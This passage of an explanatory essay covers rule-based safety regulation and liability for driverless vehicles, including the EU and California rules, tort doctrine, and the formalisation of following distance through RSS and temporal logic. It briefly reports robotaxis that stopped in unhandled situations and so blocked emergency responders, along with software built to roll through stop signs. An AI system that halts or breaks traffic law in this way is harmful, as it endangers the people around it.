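# Rule-based safety regulation for critical autonomous systems and its limits in open environments

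## What a safety rule is, and what it means for an environment to be mapped

Rule-based safety regulation controls dangerous machines through requirements written before the machines run. Railways and aviation developed under it, and governments now extend it to trains, cars, trucks and ships with no person at the controls. How well it works depends a good deal on where the machine operates.

A driverless metro train is an easy case. It runs on one track, behind fences and platform doors, where only other trains belong. The signalling system records which stretches are free, and if anything other than a train turns up on the rails, the right response is to brake.

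A robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, may reach a city intersection where a police officer is waving traffic through against the lights. The car must obey the officer over the lights, so its software has to pick the officer out from the other people in the road, read the gesture, work out which lane it is for, and keep following the last instruction if a passing truck hides the officer. In May 2026 a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did all of this except the last step. It stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo later recalled its robotaxis over the fault, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* report.

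### Rules, standards of conduct and the limits of a system

Both machines are critical cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment and a failure can kill or cause serious damage. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, count robots, drones, vehicles and industrial control systems as cyber-physical systems, and point out that nobody can undo their mistakes. A collision can't be reversed the way a wrong bank transfer can, so regulators have good reason to settle as much as they can before the machine moves. Kacianka and Pretschner add that engineers cannot test such systems completely, because they work alongside other systems that no designer knew about. This applies much more to the robotaxi than to the train.

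A rule is a requirement whose author settles both the conditions and the required action before the event. A speed limit is the plainest example. A standard of conduct is a requirement whose content a court or regulator settles only when it judges a case. "Drive with due care" is one: whether a driver took due care behind a cyclist on a wet night is a question for afterwards. (A technical standard is something else again, a published engineering document from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, ISO, on how to achieve safety or show it.)

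Real regulations mix the two, often in the same sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicle designs in the European Union. Under its original text, since amended, a vehicle that has to abandon its trip must aim to brake at no more than 4.0 metres per second squared, unless it has suffered a severe failure. At that limit, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres, and anyone with a record of its speed can check the braking rate. But the vehicle must also stop in the "safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure", and no instrument can measure whether it has. The regulation's overall safety test is also open to judgement, because it defines a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds the risk from a manually driven vehicle in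 comparable services and situations.

With the numerical rule, a manufacturer knows what to build, an inspector can test for compliance, and a member of the public can look up the requirement. The open wording covers cases that nobody wrote down, but a manufacturer cannot be sure it has complied until somebody with authority agrees.

The European regulation applies to an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of places and conditions that the manufacturer designed the system for and in which it is allowed to operate. ASAM, a car-industry standards association, gives the example of a slow shuttle whose ODD is a set of predefined urban routes, including pedestrians and cyclists. Its other example is a motorway system whose ODD is a four-lane divided road in dry conditions.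 Under the regulation, the manufacturer sets these limits, and the system must recognise when it reaches them because of rain, fog, failing light or a change in road type.

Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that older definitions of safety covered a stated environment and relied on a person to stay inside it, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. Without that person, the machine itself must detect when it has left the conditions its makers planned for, including when it crosses limits they never thought to write down.

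The system's default action is what it does when no specific rule applies or when it is too uncertain to proceed. Usually it stops. The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a standstill, that a vehicle ends up in when it cannot continue its trip. Stanford CIS (2022), explaining the industry's common vocabulary for driving automation, describes it as basically where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The word "minimal" can be an overstatement, since a car that stops in a bad place may add to the danger. Drafters of a new United Nations regulation have used the more modest term "mitigated risk condition" in at least one passage, according to a May 2026 amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

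### Three things that people call rules

People arguing about robotaxis often switch between three meanings of the word "rule". It can mean a law addressed to the maker or operator, an engineering requirement that the maker writes for its own product, or a condition in the software of the form "if this, then that".

An American recall shows why the distinction matters. Traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, but Koopman and Widen describe a driving automation system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h). This continued until a recall for safety defects, overseen by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The software broke the law by doing what its developers intended. Yet on Koopman and Widen's reading, ISO 26262, a technical standard on failures in vehicle electronics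 and software, rests on the implicit assumption that a system that perfectly carries out its design intent will be safe.

Conditions in software can multiply quickly. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe the component that decides whether a car stays in its lane or proceeds through an intersection. Engineers typically build it as a finite-state machine, a fixed set of modes with conditions for switching between them. A naive version needs fewer than five modes. After engineers patch it to handle unusual cases found in testing, it may need three interacting machines with more than 20 modes each, which allows more than 8,000 combinations of modes. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call the result almost impossible to analyse or debug.

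A single condition can still be simple. According to a company statement that Stanford CIS quotes, Waymo designed its system to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the car may occasionally request a confirmation check before it goes.

Much of a modern robotaxi's behaviour is learned from examples rather than written by a programmer as explicit conditions. Waymo has confirmed, in *Automonomous cars in spotlight as police officer attempts to pull over robotaxi*, that it uses machine learning to teach its cars how to react to unforeseen obstacles and officers' hand signals. The software may therefore contain no line of code that specifies what a raised palm means. Regulators can still set rules for such a system, because rules can apply to what the car does, however the software produces that behaviour. A speed limit works this way, and so do the driving requirements in the European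 regulation.

So a broken rule is weak evidence about how the software works. According to Waymo's analysis of the May crash, as reported by Tiền Phong, the system did not keep following the officer's command while the officer was out of view. A hand-written condition with a missing clause could fail in that way, and so could a network trained on too few examples of hidden officers. Koopman and Widen give a similar example of failure in a trained system. If the training data include too few people in yellow clothing, the system may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The company is responsible for the car's conduct in either case, but fixing a written condition is different from fixing a gap in training.

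### From mapped to open

An environment can be mapped in the literal sense. Many automated vehicles carry a detailed digital map and use their sensors to find their position on it. Operators also use the map as a safety control. For example, on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car ran into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, and the company changed its mapping and weather restrictions the same day (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026).

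In the wider sense, which matters more for regulation, an environment is mapped when somebody has recorded or controlled its layout, users and hazards well enough in advance for rules to refer to them. An open environment is one where objects, actors or events that nobody listed may appear.

An environment can be mapped in one sense but not the other. A city street may have an excellent digital map, yet anyone can step off the kerb. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Traffic signals went dark across major corridors, although the street layout still matched the map. A metro train, by contrast, has little use for a robotaxi's kind of map because it runs on rails, but its surroundings are about as well mapped, in the wider sense, as a transport system's can be.

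Most places lie somewhere between the extremes, and where they lie depends mainly on four features. The first is layout, meaning whether tracks, lanes and obstacles stay where the record has them. The second is access, because a fixed layout is of limited help if anybody may enter. The third is the kinds of actor present. It is easier to write rules for a site with only trucks, diggers and trained staff than for one with toddlers, dogs and parade floats, even if the site with trucks is busier. The fourth is whether the machine can safely stop.

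| Environment | Fixed layout | Controlled access | Known kinds of actor | Is stopping safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro on a fenced line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, though not in a smoke-filled tunnel |
| Surface mine | Changes with digging, but the operator can survey it | Yes | Mostly | Usually |
| City street | Mostly, until roadworks or an emergency | No | Only in part | Sometimes; a stopped car can block an ambulance |
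| Open sea | Charts show coasts and depths, but there are few fixed lanes | No | Only in part | Often not; ships stop slowly and then drift |
| Rough ground | Little reliable record | Rarely | No | Depends on slope and surface |

These placings are rough judgements, and a place can do well in one column and badly in another. The mine does worse than the street on layout because its roads shift as the digging moves on. It does far better on access, which may count for more, since a mine operator can ban people on foot from the haulage area and gate the entrance, while a city cannot do the same with a high street. The sea is well charted but does poorly on stopping. A place's position on the scale can also change from hour to hour. The intersection with the police officer was an ordinary signalled crossing before the officer arrived, and a metro line becomes more open while a trespasser is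 inside the fence.

The harm from a gap in the rules depends on whether the system can stop safely. If a metro train meets something that no rule covers, it can generally halt, and the passengers lose some time. On a street, stopping can itself do harm. Koopman and Widen cite numerous reports from San Francisco of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders, often by stopping to avoid a crash in a situation they could not handle.

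European lawmakers have tried to limit driverless vehicles to relatively well-mapped environments. The 2022 regulation covered vehicles operating in a predefined area, on a predefined route between fixed points, or in predefined parking facilities. But predefining an area or route doesn't control who enters it, so a bus on a predefined route through a town centre still shares the road with whoever else is using it.

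### Three claims about rules

Critics and defenders of rule-based regulation disagree over three claims that can stand or fall separately.

Legal liability can push makers and regulators towards exhaustive rules, because a court needs something definite to judge a machine by. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling through stop signs reduces rear-end collisions and improves safety overall. A company whose car did this and hit a pedestrian would still be exposed to a claim of negligent driving. But negligence is itself a standard of conduct, so liability may also push makers and regulators towards open-ended duties that can't be met just by following a list of rules.

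Another claim is that no rule set is exhaustive. Few people would dispute this in its strict sense. The European drafters listed the objects and events to which a vehicle must respond, including police officers, and stated that the list was not exhaustive. People disagree about how much danger the unlisted cases pose. There could be only a few odd cases, or a great many hazards, each very rare, that add up to a substantial risk.

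The last claim, that rules suit mapped environments better than open ones, is easy to overstate because some rules need no map. The European regulation forbids an ADS to weigh one human life against another by personal characteristics, a prohibition that means the same thing on any road. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can identify enough of the open road's hazards before deployment, but they still suggest a rule for it: a robotaxi should pull out of the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates. Nobody has to know in advance where the fire truck will be, but the car must be able to recognise it and have somewhere to pull over.

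## How legal liability creates demand for written rules

Someone who sues over a crash has to tell the court what the other side should have done. In May 2026, a Waymo car lost sight of a police officer, moved off and hit another vehicle. If someone in that vehicle sued under a rule that a car must stay put until the officer who stopped it waves it on, the case would be short, because the car's log would show that it stopped and then moved without a signal. If the law required only due care, both sides would hire experts to argue about how long a careful driver waits behind a passing truck, and neither could be sure how the judge or jury would decide.

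The manufacturer faces the same uncertainty earlier, while it is still designing the car. After a few such cases, its lawyers and insurers would like a written answer, and so would the regulator who has to decide whether the fleet may keep running. The basic argument is that liability creates demand for rules because a definite requirement makes disputes cheaper to settle and their results easier to predict. The strength of this demand depends on the kind of claim and on the legal effect a court gives to breaking or following a rule.

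### Negligence, defective products and crime

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused their loss. The American judge Learned Hand put the question of care as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

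B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. With invented figures, suppose a device for cleaning a car's sensors costs $60 a year. It would prevent an accident that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year and would do $10 million of damage. P × L comes to $100, which is more than $60, so a maker that leaves the device out is negligent on this test. Courts seldom have figures as clean as these.

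Strict product liability depends on the condition of the product, so an injured person can recover from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Design claims are somewhat less strict than the name suggests, because many American courts expect the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. That comes close to asking whether the designers took care. With a robotaxi, the claimant may need paid experts and the manufacturer's own data to find a fault inside a trained network, and few people would do that over minor damage such as a dented door.

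Criminal liability lets the state punish, but prosecutors need a person or a company to charge, and for serious offences they usually have to prove a guilty state of mind or a gross lack of care. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in 2024, but for a false report to federal investigators about a crash in which its car had dragged a pedestrian. It is much easier to prove that a report was false than that a company was criminally careless with its driving software.

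### What a breach proves, and what compliance leaves open

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) summarises US common law and is published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Many courts follow it, although they don't have to. Under Section 4, which covers claims about design and warnings, a product that breaches an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the regulation aims to reduce. If the product complies, the court counts that in the manufacturer's favour but may still find the product defective.

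A claim based on a broken safety rule can fail if the rule was meant to prevent a different risk. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost his claim because lawmakers had required the pens to stop disease from spreading between animals, not to prevent drowning.

An American exception makes compliance much more valuable. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints and the claim would have taken that choice away. A manufacturer that hopes for this protection has good reason to want detailed federal rules.

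European law treats breach and compliance similarly. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk in question. It must also presume one if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, whereas under the Restatement the breach itself makes the product defective.

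Another presumption doesn't depend on a written requirement. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. Claims about trained driving software look like obvious candidates. This presumption somewhat reduces the demand for written rules, because a claimant who can use it doesn't need to show that the car broke one.

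Under the directive, compliance is a complete defence only if it caused the defect. For example, if the law fixed the brightness of a warning lamp and the lamp dazzled a cyclist, the manufacturer could argue that the law left it no choice. A manufacturer whose car merely passed every required test could not argue this, because the tests did not stop it from making the car safer.

The manufacturer's responsibility also continues after the sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

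The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text set the date a day later, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a review of member states' progress by the law firm Reed Smith. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December. In late summer 2026, the firm counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. The other five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no public progress that it knew of. The directive allows little national variation, but the Finnish and Swedish drafts use softer wording for the presumption about complexity, which may make it easier for claimants to use. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether that wording is permissible.

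### Who answers when nobody is driving

All this assumes that there is a defendant. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two problems that arise when a machine makes its own decisions. In a responsibility gap, people helped to cause the harm by building or running the machine, but had too little control over its decisions to deserve moral blame. In a liability gap, the victim bears the loss because the machine's complexity and independence hinder a claim against its maker, operator or user. The paper traces both gaps to the unpredictability of the system and its surroundings, and to the growing transfer of decisions from people to machines. A legislature can close a liability gap by naming somebody who must pay, but that doesn't settle whether the payer is to blame.

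Police in San Bruno, California, faced a simpler form of the problem in 2025, when they stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn. They had watched the car break a clear rule, but they couldn't issue a ticket. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that this was because existing citations had to go to a licensed person and went on that person's driving record.

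Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a car's manufacturer. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the package of rules that includes this power, which was finalised on 28 April. In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the officer must record details including the alleged violation, the time and place, and confirmation that the autonomous technology was engaged. The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. According to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting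 Requirements* (2026), a company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

Press reports called these notices tickets, but the section of the regulation that creates them sets no fine. The DMV's power over the company comes from the permit. Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* quotes a DMV statement that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix a problem. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Using the permit this way makes sense for software because one correction by the manufacturer can stop a whole fleet from making illegal U-turns, while a fine may teach one driver to stop. Separately, to cover compensation for victims, a manufacturer that wants a permit for public service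 must show that it can pay court judgments through insurance, a bond or its own resources.

China's legislature is considering a similar transfer in a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading on 25 August 2026. According to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026), a state media account, the car's producer or importer would be responsible for "handling the case" when a violation occurs with a self-driving function switched on. The phrase leaves some doubt about who would finally pay for what. The ordinary rules would still apply to cars with the function switched off and to cars that only have driver assistance. All autonomous vehicles would need accident liability insurance.

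The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibilities that used to fall on the driver between companies and the person on board. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. While the car drives itself, a person on board who could take over is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding, but remains responsible for matters like insurance. If a journey has nobody in that role, a licensed operator has its own duties. These companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information or give false information about safety, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

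Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was negligent, that the car was defective or that it broke a rule, though those questions may still come up between the insurer and the manufacturer.

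### The record of what happened

The Chinese draft and the British Act both make responsibility depend on whether the system was engaged, so someone must be able to establish afterwards whether it was. A human driver can give evidence, even if it is unreliable, but when the driver's seat is empty, a court has to rely on bystanders, cameras and whatever the car recorded.

According to *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), one of the central problems of accountability is that software has to "produce, preserve, and present evidence" of proper behaviour when somebody calls it to account. As a condition of its autonomous vehicle permits, the California DMV requires a separate recorder that stores sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision in a form that nobody can edit, and the manufacturer must keep the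 data for three years. After a noncompliance notice, the department can also ask for video and the system's braking and steering commands.

Records like these are most useful where there is a rule to compare them with, such as a speed limit. They may not explain why the car acted as it did. Burton and colleagues give the example of a network that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a human being and 67% for a road sign. A recorder could store all three figures, but the court would still not know why they changed. A rule about the car's outward behaviour avoids this difficulty, because a claimant can prove a breach without explaining the network.

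Under the European Union directive, a claimant who has made a plausible case can get a court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. But the company must disclose only evidence it has at its disposal. This duty does not require a manufacturer to record anything, so a separate recording requirement like California's matters.

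### When a rule is worth writing

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and legal scholar, compared the costs of rules and standards of conduct in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Someone has to work out what a rule requires only once, thoroughly and at some expense, while under a standard of conduct, courts and the parties' lawyers redo part of that work in each dispute. Rules therefore have the advantage for situations that come up often.

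Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $200,000 to research, consult on and draft. If a dispute costs $60,000 to resolve under a duty of due care and $20,000 under the rule, the rule saves $40,000 per dispute and breaks even after five. If fewer than five disputes arise, leaving the matter to the courts is cheaper.

Suppose that driving through construction zones leads to 50 disputes. A rule for them costs $200,000 and saves $2 million. A runaway parade float might have a one in ten chance of ever producing a dispute, so a rule about floats has an expected saving of $4,000, and no rational rule-writer would spend $200,000 on it. A hundred situations as rare as the float should together produce about ten disputes. That is twice as many as it takes to justify one rule, but each situation needs its own rule, so covering them all would cost $20 million and save $400,000. The rule-writer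 is right to leave all of them to judgement, even though together they will lead to a fair amount of litigation.

These sums include only the cost of disputes. If the rule about floats would also prevent a death whenever the situation arose, and we value preventing that death at $5 million, the expected benefit rises by $500,000 and the rule becomes worth writing. Regulators of machines that can kill therefore have reason to write rules for rarer cases than parking regulators do, but they still have to think of the float beforehand and get the rule right.

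Automation also changes the calculation. A human driver can work out what due care requires when something unusual happens, but a manufacturer has to settle much of its cars' behaviour in advance, by programming or training, and thousands of cars then repeat it. Knowing beforehand what a court will expect would help the manufacturer a good deal, and Kaplow counts such guidance among the benefits of rules. On the other hand, a manufacturer can take legal advice once for its entire fleet, whereas thousands of separate drivers would each have to find out the law, so a vague duty is less of a burden for the manufacturer than it would be for those drivers.

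### How far liability favours rules

Compliance usually gives a manufacturer only a partial defence against liability, and each extra rule is also one more it could breach. The manufacturer might well prefer a few clear rules to an exhaustive set. If compliance were always a full defence, it would want the longest rulebook it could get, because each rule would add protection.

Courts have long expected firms to do more than written rules require. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the American east coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. No statute required radios and few tug owners supplied them, but Judge Hand still held the owner liable. A maker of driverless cars or ships that takes the case seriously will look for dangers that no regulator has mentioned.

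A company's written rules can also be used against it. American claimants can obtain internal manuals and design documents before trial, and courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules, although this doesn't usually decide the case. In a claim over the cars that rolled through stop signs, for example, the written setting would be damaging evidence because it would prove that the developers chose the behaviour. Reed Smith warns clients that disclosure under the new European directive may include communications with in-house lawyers, which are not privileged in many member states. Some legal departments may decide it is safest to put less in writing.

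Legislators also leave room for judgement. A manufacturer applying for a Californian permit must certify that its system obeys traffic law in its operational design domain, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of its occupants or other road users. A car may therefore cross a solid line to avoid a child, though whether this was necessary is judged afterwards.

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman propose a standard of conduct as the main test. The law would hold a "computer driver" to the duty of care that a human driver owes, and the manufacturer would be answerable when the computer driver falls short. In the case of the hidden police officer, the court would ask whether a careful person who had just been told to stop would have driven on because a truck blocked the view. The court wouldn't need a rule about hidden officers,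 and the injured person wouldn't need an expert to analyze the software. Courts already decide ordinary traffic claims this way, and a manufacturer could look to many past decisions about human drivers for guidance.

The comparison with a person has weaknesses. A car with sensors on every side can detect things that no driver could see, and a human standard might be too lenient when the car fails to use them. The standard might also be hard to apply to manoeuvres that only a machine would attempt. Still, the proposal deals well with mistakes that no person would make. No careful driver would fail to notice a construction worker because of yellow clothing, so a court could find a breach without knowing what was missing from the training data. Burton and colleagues argue for "tech neutrality" in liability law, partly so that the law doesn't give firms perverse reasons to adopt or avoid a technology.

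The case that liability produces rules rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Kaplow's analysis compares the costs of different kinds of law, but it doesn't show that anyone will write the cheaper kind. The regulator pays for the drafting, while much of the saving goes to litigants and their insurers. California's notices are an example of a legal gap leading to new rules, and the DMV spokesman cited that gap as the reason. But those rules settle who answers for a traffic violation, without adding to what a car must do. Wu Shuocheng, a car industry analyst, told Global Times that the Chinese draft could push companies to strengthen their safety verification, but this is a forecast about a law not yet in force.

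Some evidence also suggests that other pressures matter more than liability. At a November 2024 workshop described by Albiston and colleagues, 78 participants, mostly researchers, heard that businesses may see accountability more as a way to protect their reputation than as a matter of liability. They also discussed research which found that many compliance failures in software happen because developers don't know their legal obligations or are confused by them. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit can fail to influence the people who write the code. Much of the discussion concerned privacy, however, so it may not apply well to carmakers, which have large safety departments. Participants used the term "symbolic compliance" for another result, in which a company's practices don't match its public claims or audit reports.

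The best evidence that courts shape rule-writing comes from legal challenges to regulators, which are separate from liability for accidents. American law requires federal vehicle safety regulations to be "stated in objective terms". In 1972 an appeals court sent back part of a regulation on airbags and other automatic restraints because its description of the crash-test dummy was too loose to give consistent results. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), argue that such defeats helped to push the regulator, NHTSA, towards writing fewer rules and recalling defective cars instead.

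## How a rule is turned into something a machine can obey

Most traffic law would fail the test that the American regulation on automatic restraints failed in 1972, because two competent people can apply the same words to the same road and get different results. Human drivers cope with this ambiguity, but a car's software has to compare numbers that somebody has supplied in advance.

For example, section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, requires drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In the translation that *SanDRA* (2025) uses, the gap must "generally be large enough" for a driver to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. This wording does not specify how hard that vehicle may brake, how quickly the driver behind reacts, or which exceptions "generally" allows.

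In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich suggest that traffic law is vague partly because courts have to decide cases on thin evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so it can follow a more precise rule. The researchers turn a law into a formula in four steps. They collect the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and restate the duty in precise ordinary language, including when it applies. Then they define the measurable quantities the duty depends on and combine them in a logical formula. Lawyers can check the interpretation in the ordinary-language version without reading any logic. To use the formula on the road, engineers also have to monitor whether the car is meeting it and make the car respond when it isn't.

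### A safe distance in metres

The best-known formula for following distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) started from the duty of care in tort law and tried to turn that standard of conduct into a rule by defining one interpretation of it mathematically. They wanted a proof because they thought test mileage could never be enough. By their estimate, it would take about 30 billion miles to show a fatality rate of one per billion hours, and the count would restart whenever the planning software changed.

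RSS covers cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility and emergency avoidance, but its simplest rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The worst case is that the car ahead brakes hard while the follower is still speeding up, and the follower then brakes rather gently. The safe distance is the smallest gap that keeps the two apart until both have stopped. In simplified notation,

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

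where

- d is the minimum safe distance between the follower's front and the rear of the car ahead (if the sum comes out negative, d is zero);
- v is the follower's speed and u is the speed of the car ahead;
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the follower's response time;
- a is the most the follower may accelerate during that time;
- b is the least it will brake afterwards;
- B is the most the car ahead will brake.

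Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in the meantime, so it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

On a slippery road the follower may be able to brake at only 2 m/s². Its braking distance doubles to 110.25 metres and the safe distance rises to about 96 metres. If the software still used 4 m/s² and kept a gap of 40 metres, the car would obey its own rule and still hit the stationary car ahead at about 53 km/h.

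Even the figure of 96 metres depends on a guess that the car ahead can still brake at 8 m/s², perhaps because it has better tyres or has reached a dry patch. If the surface limits both cars to 2 m/s², a gap of 20.5 metres is enough.

Assuming the worst about the car ahead means setting no limit on how hard it can brake. The formula then treats that car as already standing still, and the gap in the dry-road example grows from 40 metres to 65. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for robots and people and for wet, icy or snowy roads. Everyone would then use the same numbers, but a car would still have to recognise ice to apply the right ones.

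Custom can also supply a number. German drivers learn a rule of thumb called "halber Tacho" (half the speedometer), which sets the safe gap in metres at half the speed in kilometres per hour. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets the following vehicle's minimum braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly matches this rule. At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 metres and the RSS formula with those settings gives about 48. This is a sensible way to interpret reasonable care because it builds on what people already accept, but it doesn't show that a particular car can brake at 6 m/s² on a particular day.

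### What the proof covers

RSS calls a situation dangerous once the gap between a car and the one ahead falls below the safe distance, and it prescribes a "proper response" for the car behind. During the response time, that car may do anything except accelerate harder than the assumed limit. After that, it must brake at least as hard as the assumed minimum until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay where it is.

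The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The car starts from a safe gap. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the car makes the proper response, and the safe distance already includes enough room for the worst case during that response. The episode therefore ends without a collision, with either a safe gap or a standstill, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. The car can also deal with other vehicles one at a time, by calculating the acceleration limit each one imposes and obeying the strictest.

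*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the argument for following distance with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. It then compiled the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so the guarantee applies to the code as well as the equations.

People outside a company can check a published formula, and they have found faults in this one. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrects a small error in the original derivation that Thusitha Parakrama, of the supplier Mobis Parts Europe, had reported on LinkedIn. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out a larger gap in RSS, which fails to cover a follower that can brake harder than the car ahead. For example, if both cars travel at 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, but the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at only 4 m/s², the formula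 gives a safe distance of zero because the follower would stop in less space. The follower actually needs nearly 2 metres, since it closes on the car ahead before it starts braking.

The proof also assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than B and never reverses. Even with these assumptions, a car following RSS cannot avoid every crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in on a busy road, which can do nothing to stop the cars around it from hitting it. They aim to guarantee only that the automated car never causes an accident. This addresses blame, which would concern a court, but a passenger may care more about whether the crash happens.

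### The same rule in temporal logic

RSS is a company's interpretation of the duty of care and is not based on any country's traffic code. The Munich group worked from German law and wrote its rules in metric temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The operator G means "at every moment from now on", O means "at least once in the past", and P means "at the previous moment". A time in brackets limits the period an operator covers.

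In ordinary language, the group's version of the distance rule has two parts. The automated car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead of it in its lane, even if that vehicle stops suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and spoils the gap, the car must restore it within a set time, for which the group chose three seconds. The formula, with the names shortened, is

G ( SameLane ∧ InFront ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] ( CutIn ∧ P ¬CutIn ) ⇒ SafeDistance )

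The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". Each name stands for a condition that the software can work out from positions, speeds and a lane map:

- SameLane holds if the two vehicles share at least one lane.
- InFront holds if the other vehicle's rear bumper is beyond the automated car's front bumper.
- CutIn holds if the other vehicle is straddling lanes, including the car's own, and is angled towards it.
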